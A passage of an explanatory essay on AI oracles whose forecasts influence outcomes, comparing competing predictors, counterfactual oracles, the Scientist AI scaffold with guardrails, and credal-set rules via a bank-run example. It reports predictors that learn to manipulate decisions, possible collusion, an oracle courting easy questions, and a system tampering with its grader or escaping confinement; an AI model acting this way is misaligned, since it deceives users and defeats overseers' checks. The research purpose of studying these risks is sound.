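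The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and they don't rule out inaccurate predictions about actions that nobody takes. For example, a predictor could report that the risk without extra care is 80 per cent instead of 90, and the unit would still give the care. The decision-maker could discourage this by always choosing an action on which the predictors disagree, but then even a tiny difference between their reports could lead her to a bad action. She could instead randomise among the actions she finds acceptable. This rewards honest predictions about each of those actions and never requires her to take a disastrous one.

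### Which influence competition leaves in place

The mechanism removes the reward for steering the decision-maker from one listed action to another, but it doesn't remove influence over details that the list omits. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks how much she will enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A prediction that she will dislike the meal may lead her to order something cheap. Longer lists reduce this influence, and a search that repeatedly halves the list can find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

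It also matters who reads the predictions. If the newspaper drops the conditions and prints the average of two competing forecasts for the bank, the depositors' reaction is not on anyone's list of actions. By a new calculation, the only equilibrium without randomising is then for both predictors to announce 0.1. If both announced 0.9, either could profit by switching to 0.1, because the average would fall to 0.5 and the probability of a run would be 0.476, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. This result is good for depositors but not robust, since raising the whole curve by 0.016 destroys the equilibrium at the low fixed point too.

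The newspaper could instead treat each figure it might print as an action and privately ask both predictors how likely a run would be after each announcement. Honest answers would give it the response function, including all three fixed points. Competition removes the predictors' reason to select an answer, so the newspaper would have to choose which figure to print.

A predictor with aims beyond its score could still misreport. The rewards always add up to zero, so two copies of a program that can predict each other cannot raise their combined reward by colluding. They could still collude if both cared about something else, such as which action people take. An earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves a result about groups of predictors that coordinate, but those predictors aim only for a higher score.

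The experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* simulate a decision with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplies the true probabilities. The simulated decision-maker is more likely to take actions with higher predicted value but sometimes takes others. The researcher trained the predictors through their effect on the decision so that a single predictor would learn to steer the decision.

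Of the predictors tested, the one trained alone became the most accurate on the actions the decision-maker took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the value of the decisions stopped improving. Predictors trained to compete, either against an exact copy or against a slightly different version of the same network, kept improving on both measures and led to better decisions. These differences were statistically significant. A developer who measured accuracy only on the actions taken would have preferred the predictor trained alone, even though it manipulated the decisions.

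A second experiment started from a predictor that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions of it removed the behaviour faster and more completely than training with the steering incentive switched off. Competition against an exact copy did about as well as switching off the incentive, since the two methods make nearly the same adjustments. The results held under other scoring and decision rules and with more predictors. However, they all come from a small simulation in which the researcher knew the true probabilities for every action, whereas a hospital, for example, can't check what would have happened to a patient under a treatment it didn't give.

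### What training data can and cannot settle

A developer might hope to avoid these arrangements by training an oracle on old records, in which its forecasts had no influence on anything. Rubi and Johannes argue that such records can't determine what the oracle will do when people start reading its forecasts. Many systems would fit the records equally well and then behave differently. Four of them, applied to the bank with a baseline of 0.4, would give these answers:

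| What the system has learned to do | Forecast | Probability of a run once printed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody reads the forecast | 0.4 | 0.355 |
| Revise the forecast until it agrees with its effect | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Choose the self-consistent forecast with the best quadratic score | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Maximise the quadratic score over all forecasts | 1 | 0.946 |

On banks whose depositors saw no forecast, all four would have given the same answers and earned the same scores.

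Some of these systems may still be more likely than others. Rubi and Johannes suggest that training might favour a system that reports its estimated probabilities over one that works out which report scores best, because the first is simpler and the extra step gains nothing on past data. They also think that training may well produce an oracle that optimises only its accuracy on the current question, though they know of no way to guarantee or test this. An oracle that optimised its total accuracy might choose answers that lead people to ask it more questions, preferably easy ones. Even an oracle that optimises for one question at a time might treat its answer as evidence of what its copies will say, and so take account of effects it doesn't cause.

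Training on randomly hidden answers constrains a system's behavior more than training on old records does. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the choice of which answers to train on comes after the system has answered. As long as the system can't predict that choice, it can't behave one way in training and another way in use. The last system in the table would answer 1 and score −0.20 in the hidden cases, so training would favor a system that answers 0.4.

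But hidden cases can't distinguish between systems that differ only in situations that training never includes. Dai compares a system that tries to reduce its real error with one that tries to reduce the error that the grading computer records. They behave identically until they get a chance to tamper with the computer. Even the first might try to change the event to match its forecast if it could escape its confinement. Dai concluded that training would have to produce a system that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does, and called such a system "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

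## Writing the selection rule in advance

The newspaper can also accept that its forecast will influence depositors. Its AI system would estimate how likely a run is after each figure the newspaper might print, and a rule written beforehand would determine which figure to print. The rule could be to print the forecast that does the least harm, or to print a range instead of choosing one figure.

### A predictor that leaves the choice to others

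LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system is meant to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own, and a team led by Yoshua Bengio has written a formal argument for its safety. The system has a predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a scaffold, the surrounding software that controls what gets released.

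The designers want the predictor to learn the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and a fixed collection of records. Each question has exactly one such probability. When forecasts have effects, the newspaper has to include the forecast in the question to keep the answer unique. For example, it asks "How likely is a run if we print 0.3?", and the right answer is 0.246. Asking the same question about other figures gives the whole response function, as it did with competing predictors, so the predictor never has to choose among the fixed points.

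In evaluating "if we print", the predictor must treat the printed figure as an intervention, as if someone had set it from outside. Suppose the newspaper has mostly printed high forecasts after its analysts found bad loans. Runs are then common after a printed 0.9, partly because of the forecast and partly because of the loans. A predictor that treated the figure as evidence would infer that the loans are bad, and would overestimate the chance that a sound bank suffers a run if 0.9 is printed. Under an intervention, printing 0.9 may change the predictor's beliefs about what happens afterwards, but not about the loans.

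The training process must not reward a predictor for what its released answers bring about. If the newspaper later records what followed a forecast, developers may add that record to the data for a new training run, but they may not use it to adjust or select the current predictor. The designers also state this requirement mathematically: if futures that share the same past and were equally probable beforehand are swapped, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Two equally probable self-consistent forecasts can be swapped this way, so training cannot favour one because of its consequences. The designers admit that this property is hard to test by observing a system's behaviour.

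Questions about forecasts that the newspaper has never printed are also hard to answer accurately. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open problem. One suggestion is to create toy situations in which a forecast influences its own target, and to include the results in the training data.

### How the scaffold picks a forecast

The scaffold looks for a prediction p that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing p. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p. When several predictions meet it, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. The designers accept criteria such as accuracy on the fixed training data, the size of the gap between p and f(p), and the predictor's own estimate of harm.

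In the bank example, only the estimate of harm separates the candidates. The gap is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and accuracy on old records doesn't distinguish between them. If the designers have defined harm as a run, the predicted chance of harm is 10, 60 and 90 per cent respectively, so the scaffold prints 0.1. Perdomo's general reason for having such a criterion is that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable but often undesirable.

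A guardrail then checks the chosen figure by comparing the odds of harm after releasing it with the odds after releasing nothing. Printing nothing leaves the risk of a run at the baseline of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. Printing 0.1 lowers the odds to 1 to 9, while printing 0.6 would multiply them by 2.25 and printing 0.9 by 13.5. If the guardrail blocks any forecast that at least doubles the odds, it will stop both 0.6 and 0.9. If a fault in the scaffold led it to choose 0.9, the newspaper would print nothing and the risk would stay at 0.4.

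Silence isn't the cautious option at the bank with the deposit guarantee, although the comparison assumes it is. No forecast is self-consistent there, so the scaffold may release the one with the smallest gap. If it works in hundredths, that forecast is 0.49, with a gap of 0.21. The central bank then does nothing and the risk stays at 0.7. Printing 0.50 would leave a gap of 0.40 but would trigger the guarantee and reduce the risk to 0.1. The guardrail doesn't block 0.49, because silence would have been just as bad. Two of the acceptable criteria thus favor different forecasts, and the designers don't say which criterion should come first. Somebody at the newspaper would have to choose between the more accurate forecast and the one that protects the bank.

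### Whether choosing by consequences brings agency back

Fornasiere and colleagues' own definition gives critics a good argument that the scaffold is goal-directed. Under that definition, an agent is goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by "preferring one environmental outcome to another, all else being equal". The scaffold does this when it prints 0.1 because fewer runs follow. The designers don't deny this, but reply that the agency is in a rule that people can read, whereas a system trained on the consequences of its answers might have goals that nobody wrote down or knows about.

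This reply works well in the bank example. With retraining, an owner who had bet against the bank could rig the result through the first forecast. With a scaffold, the newspaper's log would show the three candidates, the estimated harm of each and the rule that picked one, so an auditor could repeat the calculation. To rig the result, the owner would have to write down a rule that favours bank runs or tamper with the estimates, and either would leave a trace.

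Estimation errors also do limited damage when there are few candidates. If the scaffold picks one forecast over another because its estimated harm is lower, the extra harm cannot exceed the sum of the two estimation errors. The scaffold would pick 0.9 over 0.1 only if the predictor's errors added up to at least 80 percentage points.

The reply is weaker when there are many self-consistent answers. If the public copies every forecast exactly, then every forecast is self-consistent, so the scaffold prints 0 and prevents the run. That may be welcome, but the written definition of harm alone has determined the outcome.

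A system that writes advice instead of a single number might have thousands of self-consistent messages to choose from. Suppose 1,000 of them would each do harm with a probability of 10 per cent, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If the rule is to pick the message with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate would typically be about 0.4 per cent. The message would pass a guardrail that blocks anything above 1 per cent, although the guardrail would have blocked it given an unbiased estimate. Auditors could inspect the rule, but an auditor who checked only whether the scaffold had followed it would find nothing wrong.

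The formal safety argument addresses the related danger that training might produce a predictor whose errors add up to serious harm. It groups predictors by how well they fit the training target. Suppose that, at any given level of fit, at most one in a billion randomly initialised predictors is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, and the designers concede that neither the initial fraction nor the increase from training can be computed directly in practice.

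The case for expecting small values is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. Real errors are rarely independent, and the theorem doesn't assume that they are. The argument also covers only a single predictor, and the safety of scaffolds that act as agents is left to later work. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one layer among several, alongside independent verification and rules requiring human approval for some decisions.

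### Who defines harm

The designers of each system must specify the harmful event. Bengio's team calls this a very difficult normative question and doesn't try to resolve it. They remark that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their approach doesn't need such a robust definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the scaffold's choices, not what the predictor learns.

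Even in the bank example, the choice of forecast can depend on how the rule defines harm. Suppose the bank is already insolvent and its losses are growing. Depositors lose 10 per cent of their savings if a run closes it now, and 30 per cent if it survives for another year. Their average loss is then 28 per cent if the forecast probability of a run is 0.1, and 12 per cent if it is 0.9. A scaffold that minimises runs chooses 0.1, while one that minimises depositors' losses chooses 0.9. Both forecasts would be accurate, and both rules would pass an audit.

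In that example, better information about the bank might bring people to agree. In other cases, people want different outcomes. Suppose a forecast giving a candidate a 30 per cent chance of winning would come true, but so would a forecast of 70 per cent. Each party would define harm as the other's victory. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as "far from universally shared", and an audit can establish that the scaffold followed its definition of harm, but not that the definition was fair. An elected body or a regulator could set the definition for banks, since most people want to avoid needless runs, but a forecaster should not choose the winner of an election, even if it does so openly.

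Another drawback of publishing the rule is that readers may react differently once they know it. A depositor who learns that the newspaper always prints the lowest self-consistent risk may discount a forecast of 0.1 as an attempt to calm her. Suppose this halves the reaction, so that the probability of a run is the average of f(p) and the baseline of 0.4. The slope of the new response curve never exceeds about 0.62, so the curve has only one fixed point, at about 0.35, and the newspaper can no longer truthfully print 0.1. Publishing the rule may therefore remove the answer it was written to select, so a scaffold has to use a response function for readers who know the rule.

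Fornasiere and colleagues mention a way to choose without defining harm, "picking one which commits the least about the future", but they don't specify how to measure commitment. If the least committed forecast is the most uncertain one, the newspaper prints 0.6, since 0.1 and 0.9 are both closer to certainty. If it is the one that moves the probability least from the baseline, the newspaper again prints 0.6, which is 0.2 away, while 0.1 is 0.3 away. Under either measure, the rule ignores the consequences and makes a run six times as likely as it would be after a forecast of 0.1.

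### Reporting a set of probabilities

An oracle can avoid choosing a single number by reporting a set of probabilities, called a credal set. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, define credal sets as closed, convex sets of probability distributions. For an event that either happens or doesn't, such a set is an interval that includes its endpoints. The proposal for choosing a credal set initially allows any set of numbers from 0 to 1, not just these intervals.

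Write f(C) for the probability of the event once the oracle has announced the set C. If C contains a single number p, this is the familiar f(p). If C is empty, the oracle has said nothing, so f(C) is the baseline. The proposal calls a set self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}.

The parts include the empty set and C itself. A reader who is told "0.1, 0.25 or 0.4" may remember only the 0.4, or only the two lower figures. The condition requires the resulting probability to be in C whichever part she reacts to. It also requires every number in C to result from her reacting to some part of it.

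Many sets may satisfy the condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. To build it, one starts from silence:

1. Announcing nothing leads to the baseline, so put the baseline in the set.
2. Work out what would happen if the oracle announced the baseline, and add that probability.
3. Work out what would happen after each possible selection from the numbers collected so far, and add those probabilities too.
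4. Repeat until nothing new appears, adding any limits that the numbers approach.

The procedure adds each number because an earlier one requires it, so any closed self-consistent set must contain them all. If f(C) changes continuously with C, the procedure ends at the smallest such set. Tarski's theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists even without continuity. It applies because a larger set has more parts, so enlarging the set never removes any of the resulting probabilities.

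If people ignore the oracle, the smallest set contains only the baseline, which is the ordinary forecast. The same is true if the public copies any single forecast exactly. For example, if the baseline is 0.4, announcing 0.4 leads to 0.4, so the set needs no other members. The harm-minimising scaffold would have announced 0 to that public.

The rule also gives an answer where no single forecast can be right. At the bank with the deposit guarantee, the risk is 0.7 if no forecast is announced. Announcing 0.7 triggers the guarantee and lowers the risk to 0.1, but announcing 0.1 brings it back to 0.7. If the central bank reacts to the highest figure it reads, announcing both leads to 0.1. The smallest self-consistent set is therefore {0.1, 0.7}. A reader who understands the guarantee learns from this set that the risk will be one of the two figures and not something in between. The scaffold's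 least inconsistent forecast, 0.49, is far from both.

Finding a set can take a lot of computation. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, so the collection may grow from 1 number to 2, then 4, 16 and 65,536. In practice, a developer would need to restrict the sets or assume something about how people react to them.

### The startup and its broken set

The proposal comes with an example in which an oracle tells a founder how likely her startup is to succeed, and her chance of success depends on what she hears. For a single figure p the response function is

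f(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated correction leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.8, and to 0.9 from any start above it. If the oracle says nothing, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4.

A wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back towards 0.4. If the announced set has its midpoint at m and its highest and lowest numbers are a distance w apart, the probability of success is

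(1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The baseline of 0.4 enters the set first. Announcing it lowers the chance to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 and 0.4 together gives about 0.27, and announcing 0.31 alone gives about 0.23. The process continues downwards, and the smallest closed self-consistent set is everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points that include 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The rule adds nothing between 0.31 and 0.40, for example, because announcing any part of the set never leads to a probability in that range.

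This is an awkward thing to tell a founder, and it omits 0.8 and 0.9, which would also have come true. The procedure never reaches them because its corrections start at the baseline of 0.4 and can't climb past 0.8. If she had been 85 per cent likely to succeed without a forecast, the smallest set would have contained 0.9, because repeated corrections starting from 0.85 lead there.

An even-handed version of the rule again picks the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single-number forecast that would come true. For the startup, this is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. This version treats pessimistic and optimistic forecasts alike, but the founder learns very little from such a wide interval. Once she has heard it, her actual chance of success is about 0.41, close to what it was before she asked.

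### Intervals for the bank

Allowing only intervals removes the gaps. The smallest self-consistent interval is then easy to find if the response function for single forecasts is continuous and never decreases, and if reactions to ranges meet a no-overshoot condition:

f(C) lies between the lowest and the highest f(p) for p in C.

In other words, the reaction to a range is never stronger than the reaction to its most extreme figure alone would be. Under these conditions, the interval starts at the baseline and ends at the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there.

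For the bank, repeated correction leads from 0.4 down to 0.1. Any self-consistent interval must contain every forecast along the way, so it must include 0.1 to 0.4. That interval is enough, because single forecasts within it lead to risks between 0.1 and 0.355, and by the no-overshoot condition, so do ranges of those forecasts. The newspaper therefore prints "0.1 to 0.4".

The original proposal doesn't treat the bank, so the following comparison of three baselines is new.

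| Baseline | Least harmful single forecast | Smallest interval | Even-handed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.59 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.61 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Changing the baseline by two percentage points replaces the smallest interval with one that doesn't overlap it. The newspaper would need data on thousands of banks without forecasts to reliably tell a baseline of 0.59 from one of 0.61. The change doesn't affect the other two rules, because neither uses the baseline to decide which fixed points to consider.

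The smallest interval can also jump when conditions at the bank change. Suppose bad news raises both the baseline and the whole response curve. When the rise reaches about 0.038, the smallest interval switches from about 0.19–0.44 to about 0.44–0.98. The harm-minimising forecast stays at about 0.19 through that switch and doesn't jump until the curve has risen by 0.054.

An interval drawn from the baseline to the nearest attracting fixed point can end at a point the bank would never reach. With a baseline of 0.55, the nearest attracting fixed point is 0.9. But announcing 0.55 leads to a risk of about 0.538, which is below the baseline and outside the interval from 0.55 to 0.9. Repeated correction then leads down to 0.1 rather than up to 0.9.

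The no-overshoot condition may fail for the people who most need a forecast. Depositors might take a wide range as a sign that nobody knows what is going on. Suppose they react to the top figure, and each ten percentage points of width adds two points to the risk. Announcing "0.1 to 0.4" then leads to a risk of 0.415, just outside the interval. Extending the interval to include 0.415 raises the risk again, so the interval has to keep growing, past 0.6, until it reaches 1. The smallest self-consistent interval is now 0.1 to 1, and if the newspaper prints it to avoid committing itself to a forecast, it makes a run certain.

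The answer also depends on which sets the designer permits. If depositors react to the highest figure they read, with no added fear of wide ranges, and the oracle may report any closed set, the smallest one for the bank is the list 0.4, 0.355, 0.304 and so on, together with 0.1. If the oracle may report only intervals, it must include the values in between as well, which gives 0.1 to 0.4. Rounding can enlarge the answer much further. With a baseline of 0.55 the exact answer is 0.1 to 0.55, but if the newspaper rounds outwards to quarters, it must begin with 0.5 to 0.75. The upper end is now above the dividing point at 0.6, so the interval grows until it covers the whole scale. With finer rounding this is less likely, and a computer can find the answer in a limited number of steps.

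With more than two outcomes, the equivalent of an interval is a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. If the outcome probabilities respond linearly to the centre of the announced region, the smallest region wraps tightly around the baseline and all its successive corrections. It can be a thin sliver if the corrections approach the fixed point directly, or a broad polygon around the fixed point if they spiral towards it.

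### Acting on a range

A depositor who would withdraw her money at any risk above 0.2 can't tell what to do from a forecast of "0.1 to 0.4". Her choice, like every other depositor's, will depend on how she reads the range. The probability of a run is 0.355 if depositors react as they would to the top figure, about 0.2 if they react to the midpoint, and 0.1 if they react to the bottom figure. All three results are inside the interval, so the forecast is right in every case, but the oracle has left the choice among them to how depositors read ranges.

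Ranges are more useful to someone who can postpone a decision. A guardrail with a harm threshold of 0.2 could release an answer if the whole range is below the threshold, withhold it if the whole range is above, and pass it to a person if the range includes 0.2. Given only a single estimate of 0.19, it would release the answer.

Using the oracle also requires knowing how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. If a newspaper always prints "0.1 to 0.4", its records cover only the reactions to that range. There are 5,151 intervals with endpoints in whole percentage points. Measuring the reaction to each with about 370 banks, as for the baseline, would take nearly two million banks. If the no-overshoot condition holds, the newspaper can skip most of this work, because it needs only the reactions to single figures between the baseline and the fixed point. But checking the condition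 requires printing some ranges and seeing what happens.

The underlying predictor is easier to train. It can estimate a single probability for each range the oracle might announce, and developers can use an ordinary proper scoring rule to score the estimate for the announced range against what happened. They must not let the training signal pass through the choice of range, or the predictor could learn to influence that choice. The Scientist AI divides the work in the same way. A developer could use the smallest set as the written criterion for its scaffold, but the scaffold releases one number and would have to be changed to release a range.

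The advantage of this rule is that it doesn't depend on anyone's definition of harm. It also gives equivalent answers whether the newspaper asks about a run or the bank's survival, since "0.1 to 0.4" for a run means the same as "0.6 to 0.9" for survival. This is a strong reason to prefer the rule for the election, where the parties can't agree on what counts as harm, but a weaker one for the bank. With a baseline of 0.61, the newspaper would print "0.61 to 0.9" under the rule, which makes a run slightly more likely than silence would, and perhaps much more likely. A forecast of 0.1 would also have come true. Although the oracle had no preference for a run, the people who wrote the rule could have foreseen this result, and the depositors could reasonably ask them why they ruled out the better forecast.
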